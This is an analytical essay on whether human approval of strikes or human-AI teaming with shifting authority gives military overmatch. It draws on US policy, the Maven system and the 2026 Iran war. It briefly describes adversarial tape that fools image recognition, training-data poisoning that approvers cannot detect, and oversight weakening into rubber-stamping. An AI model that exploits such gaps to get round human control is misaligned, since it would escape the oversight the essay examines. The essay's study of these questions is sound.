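# Human-in-the-Loop Control and Human-AI Teaming in Military AI: Can Either Deliver Operational Overmatch?

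## What the loop, the team and overmatch mean

Human-in-the-loop control and human-AI teaming are two doctrines for dividing work between people and artificial intelligence (AI) in armed forces. Human-in-the-loop control requires a person to approve a given action, such as firing on a target, before a machine can take it. In human-AI teaming, people and AI systems divide and exchange tasks and authority as the situation changes. For example, a commander may approve every shot in the morning and only supervise the machine in the afternoon. Some analysts would go further and have people set limits in advance, then let the machine act within them. The debate is over whether any of these arrangements can deliver overmatch, an advantage large enough that the opponent cannot use its own forces effectively. The answer depends on what the people in the system do, and the terms for describing that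 are less precise than they seem.

### One strike from detection to assessment

The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a case in which aerial reconnaissance finds a formation of enemy tanks. Twenty minutes later, a brigade launches a swarm of drones to attack it, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover.

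Even this short episode involves many decisions. A person or software has to find the vehicles in the imagery and establish that they are hostile tanks. The next steps are to judge whether the formation is worth attacking and lawful to attack, choose a weapon, launch the drones, search again once they are overhead, attack each vehicle, and assess the damage. AI can do some of the work at every step, so a person can be involved at any step, at several, or at none after the launch.

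If an operator watches the video from each drone and must confirm each tank before the drone dives, the operator is in the loop, because the drone cannot attack without approval. If the drones pick their own tanks while a supervisor watches and can call them off, the supervisor is on the loop, because the drones attack unless that person stops them. If the brigade releases the swarm over the valley with orders to attack any armor, and nobody approves or supervises the individual attacks, people are out of the loop.

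The officer who approved the formation as a target before it broke up clearly made a decision. But in Just Security's reading, the Pentagon's definitions do not settle whether a drone that then hunts for individual tanks is still carrying out that decision.

### Where the loop begins and ends

The phrase human in the loop comes from the study of control systems. DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) found it in a 1965 review by M. J. Pedelty for NASA, which divided control systems into those that contained a human and those that did not. By 2020 the phrase had several variants. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the command that defends North American airspace, told senators that in some American systems "the human is the loop," and that he wanted to move to a human on the loop.

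DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, would drop the terms "in," "on" and "out of the loop" altogether, partly because which one applies to a person depends on the process being described. He gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop for driving the car but only on the loop for keeping a safe distance. Similarly, the officer in the tank strike is in the loop for choosing the target but out of it for the individual dives. "Human in the loop" therefore means little unless the writer specifies which action needs a person's approval.

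He also objects that the phrase sets no standard for the quality of the involvement, so a person who taps "approve" after a glance counts the same as one who studies the imagery for an hour. Both objections are fair, but DiNapoli's preferred standard, "meaningful human control," is no better settled, as Just Security points out. The loop terms remain usable as long as writers specify the action each one refers to.

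The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous one whose operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a briefing for members of Congress, equates semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop, supervised ones with a human on the loop, and fully autonomous ones with a human out of the loop.

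The idea of a human in the loop only roughly fits the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. Such a weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target, provided that an operator decides what it attacks. The operator can choose a specific target group instead of picking out each vehicle. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a particular model of tank does not. A drone swarm sent to attack a particular column of tanks is therefore a semi-autonomous weapon, while the same drones running the same code would be an autonomous weapon if sent to attack any T-72 in a valley.

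A weapon's category can also depend on the policy for using it. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, since the aircraft can carry out a whole mission by itself. Yet according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator must make the final decision to engage or abort. Just Security concludes that the Altius could be an autonomous weapon but that its users reportedly operate it as a semi-autonomous one.

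### Software that recommends and weapons that choose

Much military AI consists of decision-support systems, which find, rank or recommend targets or plans but do not themselves use force. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, software that assembles a common intelligence picture and supports targeting. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made it a formal program of record and, in effect, the core of the Pentagon's effort to connect the services' command systems.

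In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) distinguishes software that informs a lethal decision from software that makes it. In 2009 he led a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan that fired on the wrong position. He thinks software that fused the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he wants to keep software that makes lethal decisions out of close ground combat.

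Directive 3000.09 similarly excludes systems that are not weapon systems, which on a plain reading leaves out stand-alone targeting software. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, criticizes this exclusion. The Pentagon's definition depends on what a system does, whatever its physical form. CSIS argues that software that fuses sensor feeds, assigns targets and determines when to strike them is selecting and engaging targets just as much as a drone with a warhead is. CSIS would extend the definition to any agent, in a munition or in a command post, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

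CSIS has the stronger argument about the definition, but it is partly describing the future, since it expects such software to work without an operator in the loop "soon." As long as a person must approve each strike the software proposes, the software is decision support with a human in the loop. This is true even if the person approves every strike, so the label alone is poor evidence of control.

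Sources disagree about how close armed forces have come to weapons that choose for themselves. Just Security describes Russia's V2U, a drone that attacks by crashing into its target, as reportedly able to complete the whole kill chain with no operator. CSIS holds that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a single platform, though the V2U comes closest. Israel's Harpy drone arguably met the American definition in the early 1990s, because it could detect, attack and destroy enemy radars by itself. The disagreement is probably partly about how broad a task the weapon must handle, since homing on a radar signal is a much narrower job than telling a tank from a tractor in a ruined village.

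### Authority that moves

The idea of human-machine teams entered American defense policy through the Third Offset, which the Pentagon began in 2014 to regain a military edge over its strategic competitors, chiefly China and Russia. An offset is a technological answer to a rival's strength. In the 1950s, the United States used nuclear weapons to counter a much larger Soviet military. When the Soviet nuclear arsenal caught up in the 1970s, the United States turned to precision-guided munitions and stealth aircraft. In *Accelerating Decision-Making Through Human-Machine Teaming*, Palmer lists the five technologies of the Third Offset: learning machines, human-machine collaboration, machine assistance for human operations, human-machine combat teams, and networked autonomous weapons. Three of the five combine people and machines, and the last can operate without people, so the Third Offset included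 both teaming and autonomy.

Palmer, an Air Force electronic warfare officer whose essay won a 2024 doctrine contest, complained that the service still had no framework for using these technologies in running a campaign. His proposal shows how "teaming" differs from the loop and how the two are similar.

Palmer's example is air defense. When radar picks up a suspicious drone, one authority identifies it, another commits an aircraft or missile battery against it, and a third gives permission to fire. This works for one drone but less well when an opponent flies many at once in different parts of the theater, because the same few officers must advance several kill chains at the same time. Handing some of the work to regional commanders helps until they are overloaded too. Palmer would let the air commander change the mode of the engagement authority so that the machine engages drones unless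 the commander overrides it. The commander could announce the change in written instructions before the attack or by voice during it. Where the rules of engagement are restrictive or the target is of high value, Palmer would keep more of the human oversight.

Palmer wants commanders to choose among human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop modes. He calls all three of them frameworks for human-machine teaming, and much military writing does the same. Under that usage, human-in-the-loop control is a kind of teaming, so it makes no sense to ask which of the two is better. But Palmer defines the out-of-the-loop mode as having no human involvement in the process, and it is hard to see how that mode counts as teaming.

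The underlying disagreement is over whether the approval step should stay fixed. Defenders of human-in-the-loop control want the machine to wait for a person's approval before it takes a given action, however heavy the workload. Defenders of teaming want a commander to be able to move that authority towards the machine and back again. The term "human-AI teaming" is best reserved for this second doctrine. Moving authority raises problems that a fixed approval step does not, such as who may change the mode, on what evidence, and whether people who have been watching for hours can take the decision back in time.

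Another common picture of the team is a person commanding machines as a leader commands subordinates. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed jets, the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly alongside crewed fighters. Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, described the pilot in 2022 as "calling plays" for them. DiNapoli asks whether a pilot who calls the play is in the loop when a jet departs from that play to meet a sudden threat, and finds no agreed answer. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former head of NATO, counts a person who only gives the initial order as out of the loop, though most people would say the pilot is on the team.

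### Overmatch and the decision cycle

Claims about speed in this debate usually rest on the observe-orient-decide-act cycle, or OODA loop, a model of combat associated with the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. A force observes by gathering reports. It orients by working out what the reports mean, given what it already knows and expects. Then it decides and acts, the action changes the situation, and the cycle begins again. In Palmer's air defense case the radar contact belongs to the first step and the identification to the second; the commitment of a weapon and the permission to fire are decisions, and the interception is the act. A side that completes the cycle sooner can leave the other responding to a situation that no longer exists. (This loop is a different thing from the one in "human in the loop," which is whatever process a person controls, although writers often slide from one to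 the other.)

Palmer concludes from the model that as long as people make the decisions, they will be the limiting factor, and better software around them will help only up to a point. That is plausible for a drone swarm minutes from its target, but much less obviously true when the slow step is moving a missile battery or waiting for a satellite to pass overhead.

Overmatch is the advantage that speed is supposed to bring, and officials tend to use the word without explaining it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed to hasten the adoption of AI in national security, refers once to "technical overmatch" and once to "technological overmatch" but defines neither. Both phrases suggest having better equipment than the other side, but an opponent can buy similar models, hide from sensors, jam the links or send more decoys than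 anyone has time to sort. When AI is used in command, overmatch has to show in the decisions themselves, and there are three things to compare.

Speed is the time from first detection, or from a commander's question, to a usable decision. What counts as fast depends on the opponent. The brigade in the tank strike might have been quick by its own past standards, but it was still too slow for tanks that had begun to scatter.

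Volume is the number of decisions a force can make in a given period with the people it has. It needs to be measured separately from speed, because a second approving officer can double volume without making any single decision faster. CSIS estimates that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small piloted drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, a payload engineer and a commander who decides whether to strike. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. If one officer needs two minutes to approve each target, that officer can approve thirty an hour. If sensors detect forty targets an hour, the backlog grows by ten every hour.

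Quality also matters, meaning whether the force attacked what it meant to attack, lawfully, and whether doing so served the objective. It is harder to count than speed and volume, so assessments tend to leave it out. Ramos's experience shows that a decision can be quick and still go wrong. Twenty hours into a firefight, his platoon had radio intercepts of the enemy closing in, snipers who reported movement, and a machine-gun team that confirmed it. Every input agreed, but two Rangers were wounded after he gave the order.

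Each comparison is with an opponent. A staff that plans in half the time it needed last year has gained no advantage if the enemy's staff has improved as much. An experiment in which officers with AI outperform officers without it therefore measures only a possible component of overmatch. Demonstrating overmatch itself would require a contest against an adapting enemy that also has AI. The three quantities also conflict, since the surest way to approve more targets faster is to spend less time examining each one.

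### What American rules require

US policy does not require a human in the loop. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), this means that humans must be involved in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. Someone has to judge the conditions in which the weapon will fight and choose to send it, but after that the weapon may act on its own. A commander who studies the valley, concludes that only enemy armor is likely to move there, and releases the swarm for an hour may have met the standard, even though nobody approves each attack. The policy also does not ban lethal autonomous weapons, although a number of news reports have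 said it does (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026).

The directive's requirements mostly concern design and procedure. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Commanders and operators remain bound by the law of war and the rules of engagement. An autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service, though the deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review. So are operator-supervised weapons that protect bases and crewed vehicles, ships or aircraft against sudden or massed attack, provided they select only equipment as targets. This last exemption is relevant to speed and volume because it shows that the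 Pentagon already accepts a person on the loop as enough for certain kinds of defense.

The United States has declined to say how much human judgment is "appropriate". According to Just Security, its mission to the United Nations explained in a 2016 statement that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level changes with the weapon's operating environment. American delegates have kept to this position in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* describes them resisting other states' calls for binding language on "context-appropriate human judgment and control" throughout a weapon's life. The flexible standard lets a commander decide whether a human should be in, on or out of the loop for a given mission, but it also makes a breach hard to prove, since each arrangement could be appropriate in some circumstances.

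The directive's wording may soon change. In June 2026, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported disagreement in Washington over whether the existing safeguards were adequate. The White House memorandum of June 5 gave the defense secretary (now called the secretary of war by the administration) 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version had been publicly reported by early December, so the 2023 wording appears to stand. Whether or not the directive changes, Congress may put its key phrase into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee included "appropriate levels of human judgment" in its draft of the defense bill for fiscal year 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

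One American rule did name a human in the loop. A 2024 White House framework, which DiNapoli quotes, barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from actions critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The June memorandum rescinded the 2024 national security memorandum on AI and its "associated guidance," so it is unclear whether the framework and its nuclear rule are still in force.

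## The case that human approval is enough

Directive 3000.09 allows missions with nobody in the loop, but Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command and commander of the 2026 air campaign against Iran, has said that he keeps people there. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes his March 11 promise that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." He added that AI tools could cut processes that once took hours or days to seconds.

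If Cooper is right on both points, a force could automate everything up to the decision to strike, get nearly all of the available speed and still keep control through human approval. This holds if most of the time in a kill chain goes to searching for targets, combining data and planning, and if AI shortens that work. Approving a strike must also take only a small share of the total time, so that keeping the step adds little delay. Finally, the person who approves must bring judgment, answer for the result and have some chance of noticing when an enemy has deceived the machine.

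### Where the time goes

The evidence that search and data handling dominate the kill chain comes mostly from people who worked in it. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel, founded Project Maven, the program that produced the Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes an interview in which he recalled that before such tools his people spent 97 percent of their time getting the data together and 3 percent analyzing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that staff used to move detections by hand through eight or nine systems to get from a target to a strike, and that Maven does this in one system. Both men were recalling work on a system they built or run, so the 97 percent is best taken as an impression.

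Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), give a more careful breakdown of the joint air tasking cycle, the routine American commanders use to plan a day of air missions. The cycle takes 72 hours from the first guidance to the first takeoff. Setting objectives takes 12 hours, developing and ranking targets takes 24, matching targets to weapons, aircraft, crews and tankers takes 30, and writing the detailed orders takes 6. AI could speed up the last three stages, which total 60 hours of work, some of it overlapping. Staffs still build much of the target list in spreadsheets and slides, and struggle to keep the copies consistent. Software like that used by delivery companies might cut the scheduling step from 12–18 hours to a few, including human review.

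This supports the first two premises, although the software for the air cycle is still a proposal. It is weaker evidence about approval, which is not a separate stage in the breakdown. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, wrote in 2016 that for many uses a person could stay in the loop without much delay, because that person would only authorize targets and would not have to steer the weapon. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, quotes him in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026).

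Two reported gains show how much time AI can save elsewhere. Brigadier General John Cogbill of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps described the first in August 2024, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. In a late 2020 exercise, troops used satellite imagery and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank, then sent the target data to a Marine missile system. This "digital target pass" took 743 minutes, but by 2024 it took less than one. The baseline is the corps's own first attempt, however, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note did not go especially well.

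The other gain comes from the Iran war. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told senators in May 2026 that his staff used to need 20 to 30 minutes to get top-secret intelligence about threats to an aircrew. AI tools now convert the data to a lower classification and deliver it in two or three seconds, Seck (2026) reported in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*. Conley's team did this by moving people from in the loop to on the loop. But they automated the delivery of a warning, which a strict rule about approving strikes would not have prevented.

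AI can also speed up approval. Air University's *Human-Machine Teaming and the Human-Technology Interface* summarizes a 2025 paper by Captain Hudson Pearce on defending against small drones that arrive too fast for operators to work out a response. Pearce would have AI process the sensor data and present a few options, such as jamming or destroying a drone. A person would then choose among them.

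### Maven's output, and who counted it

The best-known figure, from Central Command, is that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. Press reports, including a Washington Post story that appeared in The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), linked the strikes to AI. CSIS writes that Maven helped achieve "a tenfold increase over what was possible in the pre-MSS era," but gives no figure for that era. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, cites experts who put the first day at roughly twice the scale of the "Shock and Awe" assault on Iraq in 2003. If they are right, the United States could already strike hundreds of targets in a day in 2003, without Maven. The tenfold figure may describe how fast staff can process targets, since CSIS elsewhere credits computer vision with a tenfold gain in targeting speed.

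It is also unclear how much of the first-day total was due to AI. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of Project Maven, told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the count "doesn't have to be because of AI," although Central Command says AI sped up its work. The Pentagon and Palantir, the company that builds Maven, declined to comment on the system's performance, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Opening-day strikes also draw on targets that planners chose before the war, and on aircraft and missiles assembled for the purpose. After three weeks the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to a CSIS estimate in Al-Monitor. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by American forces in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

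Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and about 5,000 afterwards. If so, the force in Iran struck only a fraction of the targets its software could process. A shortage of aircraft, munitions or worthwhile targets may have limited the strikes, which would support the case for human approval. But slow approval would produce the same gap, and only data on approval times could show which explanation is right.

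In *Building the Tech Coalition*, published by CSET, Probasco (2024) reported that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, had matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in American military history. Probasco's team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and attended one development exercise. The evidence therefore comes largely from people with a stake in the program, and the comparison is between practice targets and a real invasion. Probasco gives no target count or error rate for it. Still, the claimed difference is a hundredfold, so the reduction in staff could be large even after a generous allowance for bias.

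The same paper is a source for the figure of 1,000 targets an hour, which is the number of good decisions Army leaders hope firing units will one day make on the battlefield. That number includes decisions to leave a target alone, so it is not comparable with 1,000 strikes in a day.

### Why cheap prediction calls for more judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, argue that better software will make people more important rather than replace them. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action, which correspond roughly to the steps of the OODA loop. Prediction means filling in missing information from available data, for example inferring from a blurred shape that a truck carries a missile launcher. Judgment means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. No amount of imagery can settle whether destroying the launcher justifies the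 danger to the family next door, because that is a matter of judgment.

The rest of the argument is economic. When a product's price falls, demand rises for whatever people use with it, so cheaper bread increases demand for butter. AI has a similar effect by making prediction easier. A headquarters that once identified ten possible launchers a day may now identify a thousand, and somebody has to decide what to do about each. Goldfarb and Lindsay see the same pattern in earlier technology. Machines took over movement and firepower in the industrial era and the collection of information in the digital era, and each time human work moved to another part of the cycle.

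They allow for exceptions. If people can state in advance exactly which action to take under which conditions, one act of judgment can cover many cases and the machine can do the rest. How far this works depends on the data and on the difficulty of the judgment:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Judgment is easy to define** | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics | Automation is risky and may hit the wrong target |
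| **Judgment is difficult** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

The theory gives good reason to want human judgment somewhere in the process, but less reason to have a person approve every strike. A commander also exercises judgment when writing rules of engagement, and where only enemy armor is likely to move, those rules may work as well as an officer watching each drone. The need for individual approval therefore depends on how many targets such rules can't cover. Goldfarb and Lindsay think there are many, because information in war is unreliable and goals are often disputed.

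Software has also come closer to making judgments since they wrote. CSIS cites a former technology chief for Maven who says that language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action. Somebody must still set the operation's goal, but that person may increasingly be choosing from options written by software.

### Approval as an act of command

A different argument rests on the authority that military doctrine gives commanders. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau, an Army officer who works with AI, makes it in Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026). The Army's targeting manual, FM 3-60, describes targeting as a command process in which a force repeatedly decides what to attack, detects it, attacks it and assesses the result. The commander has the final say on targets and on how much risk to accept. Software can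 sort and rank possible targets, but the commander remains responsible.

Several people contribute before the commander decides, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), which follows an account by Shashank Joshi of The Economist. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and a list of places that nobody may strike. A specialist matches targets to weapons, and a lawyer advises on the consequences. Planners turn the result into a war plan, which the operations staff use to write orders for the units. Defense One adds that Pentagon policy still requires people to select all targets. That is stricter than Directive 3000.09's rule for weapons, which requires only "appropriate" human judgment.

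On this view, removing the commander's approval would save one step in a long process and leave nobody clearly answerable for the strike. The argument is persuasive for planned attacks on fixed sites, but less so for defending against a drone swarm, because any staff work must be done before the attack begins.

Doctrine also establishes who makes the decision, but not how well that person checks the AI's recommendation. Fecteau concedes that AI recommendations can sound certain, which leads reviewers to increasingly confirm the model's logic instead of challenging it. Manson told GZERO Media about an Army artillery targeter who was skeptical at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea of why the machine had flagged each target. In the Iranian town of Minab, review also failed to stop the strike on a school that old intelligence still listed as a military site.

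Faster software may make such failures more likely. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that when AI moves information quickly, leaders may underestimate how much staff and time the judgments left to people need. They add that speeding up a process rarely improves operations much unless the military also changes who decides, who validates and who oversees.

### A legal minimum of human time

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to protect that time by law, more for military effectiveness than for ethical reasons. The group accepts that autonomy is useful, especially when jamming cuts the link between a weapon and its operator. But it argues that the conditions that make autonomy attractive are also the ones in which AI models are most fragile, operators trust them most, and nobody can catch a mistake.

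Older automated defenses such as the Navy's Aegis follow written rules, so engineers can trace an error afterwards. Machine-learning models learn their rules from examples and can fail without warning when conditions change. Maven's image-recognition software was trained mainly on images from the Middle East, particularly Afghanistan, and was of little use in Ukraine until its developers added images from Ukraine.

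An enemy can also cause such failures deliberately. Researchers have put pieces of tape on a stop sign and made an image-recognition system read it as a speed limit sign. A person would still see a stop sign, which is the best argument for human approval as a defense against deception. The argument does not extend to attacks that corrupt the data from which a model learns. The group admits that neither the operator nor the system could detect such an attack as it happened, and an approver who sees only the model's output is no more likely to detect it. Human approval protects against deception only if the approver has an independent source of information and the time to consult it.

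The group's sharpest claim is that supervision on the loop becomes rubber-stamping. Its main evidence is the Patriot, an air defense missile system that shot down a British Tornado jet during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The operator had less than ten seconds to act. The Army responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that firing would require a deliberate human step. Then a tactical director ordered launchers to "ready" as a preparation, but the order automatically started an engagement that led to a second friendly-fire loss. The director either had not known this would happen or had forgotten it under pressure.

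The Patriot case shows that a person can be nominally in charge while the machine decides. But the Army had introduced the standby step to put a person back in the loop, so the second loss is evidence against badly designed approval as much as against supervision. Automation bias also affects people who click "approve" as well as people who watch. In his 2025 thesis, Major Michael Brode favors keeping a person in the loop to complete the kill chain. He would train operators both with and without the automation, so that they know when to override it and can still work if it fails.

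Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes giving a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule if the mission required it, provided they notified Congress, and defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt. The group also wants the Pentagon to certify AI systems before awarding contracts, with a document for each system listing its training data, known failures and unsuitable uses.

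A five-second minimum would barely delay a strike that took days to plan, but its benefit is less certain. Citing studies of situational awareness, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, the group concludes that people cannot build even minimal awareness in less than about three seconds and gain little after about seven. Judging whether a truck carries soldiers or farm workers is harder than looking up at a road. The group also says that manual and automatic modes do not differ meaningfully when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, a range that includes its own minimum. It presents the five seconds as a precondition for oversight, not a guarantee of it. The more important effect may be legal, since anyone who wanted to remove the human decision would have to justify doing so.

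### From targets struck to overmatch

Even if human approval hinders a force very little, the case for it still requires evidence that a force which keeps it gains a decisive advantage. The Iran figures mostly measure volume. The White House's count of 13,000 targets includes more than 2,000 command-and-control sites and 1,500 air defense targets, but it does not show what Iran could still do afterwards. Defense One reports that Joshi sees "operational excellence" in the campaign but no causal mechanism linking the targets to the aims of the war. The figures also do not compare the campaign with one fought without the approval step, so they cannot show how much the step hindered it.

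The opponents in American campaigns have also been weak. The military first fielded Maven's algorithms in Somalia and has used the system on the largest scale against Iran. The war in Ukraine tested Maven against Russia, a much stronger opponent, but Ukrainians did the fighting. Manson told Hendrix that the system was helpful there but still not good enough. By mid-May 2026, Seck reported, hostile fire had brought down two American aircraft over Iran, an F-15E and an A-10. An enemy that can do so little to stop the strikes leaves its attacker plenty of time to review them. Manson also said that the future war she had in mind when writing her book, in which the United States and China both use AI faster than people can think, has not happened.

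Goldfarb and Lindsay doubt that AI will make such wars decisive. They expect a clever enemy to change the problem the AI has learned to solve, and to use disinformation, subversion and moral controversy to attack the judgment its opponent relies on. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2021), their longer article, they predict uncertainty, organizational friction and chronic controversy in wars fought with AI. A force that depends on human approval would give such an enemy an obvious target, because every convincing decoy or disputed strike takes up the time of the people who must approve the next strike.

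## The case for human-AI teams with shifting authority

Adding officers to approve strikes would ease the backlog that decoys create. Advocates of human-AI teaming think a more serious problem would remain, because officers would still give approval at the end of a process that software has already shaped. They want people to steer the machine earlier and authority to shift between people and machines as time pressure, risk and confidence change.

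### Why the last step may be too late

Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University made this argument in several essays in 2026. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, they call the standard promise that no machine will use lethal force without human approval "as obvious as it is wrong." By the time an officer sees a proposed strike, algorithms may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets. Suppose software detects 400 objects, discards 370 and displays the other 30 in order of priority. An officer who carefully studies all 30 and rejects five still has had no say over the 370. Requiring approval at every earlier step would fix this, but would lose the speed that made the software attractive.

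Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, describe a gradual shift in human authority. At first the software collects data and makes recommendations, and people decide. Later it filters and ranks the information before anyone looks at it, so the decision-maker becomes a supervisor with less time to think. With still more autonomy, human authority moves to the people who design, program and authorize the system. The essay also warns that if the data system that proposed a strike also assesses the damage, commanders may infer success without observing it.

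The evidence for this argument is thin. In a follow-up essay, Annett and Giordano say that early intelligence systems have already narrowed the options people see, but they name no system and give no figures. The problem should also be smaller where reviewers have their own sources, such as a lawyer's separate list of protected sites. And the argument shows only that final approval is not enough, so a force could keep the approval step and also steer the software earlier.

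Peter Layton thinks the machine could influence even strategy. In *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, published by the Royal United Services Institute, a London defense think tank, he argues that AI can model attrition, because people and equipment can be counted, but cannot model an enemy's will to fight. Teams may therefore drift toward positional warfare, in which each side holds favorable ground and wears down whoever attacks. He suggests that Ukraine's decision-support software contributed to its turn to such fighting in 2023, but concedes that nobody can prove it. He recommends that designers deliberately choose how much weight to give the human and the machine.

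### What a team requires

The human-factors basis for teaming comes largely from *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of the US National Academies. It defines a team as two or more members with common goals, assigned roles and interdependence. A soldier's rifle and map are not team members because they have no role of their own to perform. Software can be a team member if it works with some independence and the other members' work depends on it.

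The report cites three principles from NASA research. People and machines should communicate in both directions about the mission's goals and the reasons for actions. The automation should make clear what it is doing and why. The operator should be able to reassign tasks during the mission. In air defense, this could mean that the officer checks the software's identifications, and the software warns the officer before they fire on an aircraft it has classified as friendly. When a raid begins, the officer could hand the small drones over to the software and keep the decision on anything that might be an airliner.

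Sharing goals is difficult. *‘Human-AI Teaming’*, a review of the report, highlights the committee's own remark that "the true meaning of goal alignment is unclear." One reason is that a force has goals at several levels, so ground troops and pilots in the same operation may have different aims.

The National Academies committee judges that a human-AI team will outperform a person or an AI working alone only if people can understand and predict what the AI does, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions with its input, and control it in time. The committee also says that a human should be in charge, partly because people are legally and morally responsible and partly because they perform better when they are engaged. The second reason limits how far authority can shift, because someone who has handed over every task for three hours is ill prepared to take one back.

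These conditions are expert opinion, and the committee acknowledged that no existing model could predict which mix of people, machines and procedures would work best. It also found that many measures of team performance ignored the demands of real operations. It proposed better measures, including the time the AI needs to resolve an uncertainty divided by the time available, which should be far below one. If software takes 40 seconds to establish that a radar contact is a drone, and the crew has 60 seconds in which to act, the ratio is 0.67 and the crew has 20 seconds left. The committee also found that AI in 2022 fell well short of the criteria for a good teammate. AI has improved enormously since then, but a more capable system is not necessarily easier to predict or control. Finding out whether people and AI decide better together requires studies of their joint performance.

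### Writing intent into the software

Annett (2026) proposes the first of three designs for shifting authority in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*. She would keep a human in the loop for decisions that commit the force or risk escalation, and on the loop when tempo matters more. She adds a third position, "near the loop," from which a person continuously influences how the system frames problems and what thresholds it uses. Authority moves among these three positions as tempo, uncertainty and the risk of escalation change.

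Annett and Giordano call the full design Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm. Before the operation, people translate the commander's intent into constraints the software may not break, weights that rank its aims, and rules for tightening or loosening control. The software then acts within these terms, and the weights change with conditions. Their design also requires human approval at set escalation thresholds, outputs that people can understand, and logs that investigators can audit.

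The Breaking Defense article expresses this with a formula borrowed from signal processing. A(*f*) describes the AI's behavior by frequency. Low frequencies are things that change slowly, such as policy and the commander's intent, and high frequencies are quick reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(*f*), sets how strongly each frequency is expressed, like the equalizer on a stereo, and applying it to A(*f*) produces the resulting behavior, S(*f*). In a tense standoff, W would turn down the quick reactions and leave policy and the commander's intent at full strength, while during a missile raid it would let more of the quick reactions through.

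The mathematics is still rough. The article gives no values for W and does not explain how to measure the frequency of a decision to fire. Its text defines S(*f*) as the resulting behavior, but the figure caption defines it as supervisory constraints. Annett and Giordano say they are developing the idea with fuzzy logic, which would allow authority to be partly human and partly machine.

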